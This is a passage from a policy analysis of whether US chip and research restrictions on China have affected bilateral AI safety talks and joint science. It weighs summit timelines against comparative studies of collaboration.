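| Tighter controls, 17 October 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration; on 15 November the leaders agree to hold AI talks |
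| Tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars, 14 May 2024 | The Geneva AI talks take place the same day, but no second round follows |
| Further arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | China suspends nuclear arms control talks on 17 July |
| Controls on memory and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 | China bans mineral exports the next day; on 13 December the two countries renew a narrower science agreement |
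| Data-centre rule, 16 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet three days later, with AI safety still on the agenda |

In this list, China broke off talks only after disputes over Taiwan. In July 2024 its foreign ministry said that US arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the trust needed for nuclear talks, so Chinese officials sometimes punish Washington by ending a safety dialogue. They have not publicly done this over chip controls. They responded to the 2024 controls with economic measures, which makes sense if they want to use minerals to get the controls lifted.

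In the 2026 case, the Treasury, which runs the American side of the AI dialogue, also wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xi still called for cooperation against AI risks, but the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. The specialists' session planned for later that month has not been publicly confirmed, and the chip dispute may have delayed it.

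The dates can't establish whether restrictions harm cooperation. Governments plan summits months ahead and may hurry or delay a new rule to suit the summit. Nobody can know how the same summit would have gone without the rule, or which proposals officials quietly dropped. Other events also intervene. For example, Huang, the leading opponent of chip controls, resigned days before the November rule and returned to his job a week after it. With only seven cases, one different outcome would change the pattern noticeably.

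### What happened to joint research

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tracks more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, before and after the NIH began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018. It compares those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with people in other countries. After the investigations began, the group with Chinese colleagues became less productive relative to the other, especially in fields with more NIH money and more Chinese collaboration. A more general cause, such as a cut in funding, would probably have slowed both groups equally.

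*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found effects on students as well. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Scientists in China also used American research less, but American scientists' use of Chinese research did not fall. The United States may therefore have lost some influence on how Chinese scientists work, including on safety.

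These studies are better evidence than summit dates because they have comparison groups, but they measure the effect of investigations and general hostility, not of chip controls. The pandemic also disrupted travel to China from 2020 and may have hurt scientists with Chinese colleagues more than others.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* shows that the number of joint American and Chinese papers on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. That slowdown came before the first chip controls, so they can't have caused it. Some contact has continued despite newer restrictions. American and Chinese biosecurity experts met in Beijing in November 2025, six months after Trump's order on research funding.

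The effects of the NIH data ban are easier to isolate than those of any summit, because the ban affected particular databases on a known date. Researchers could compare joint papers that depend on those databases with similar papers that use open data. If only the first group declined, the ban would be the likely cause. A decline in both would suggest that scientists were avoiding each other for other reasons, and that reopening the databases would not be enough to restore collaboration.
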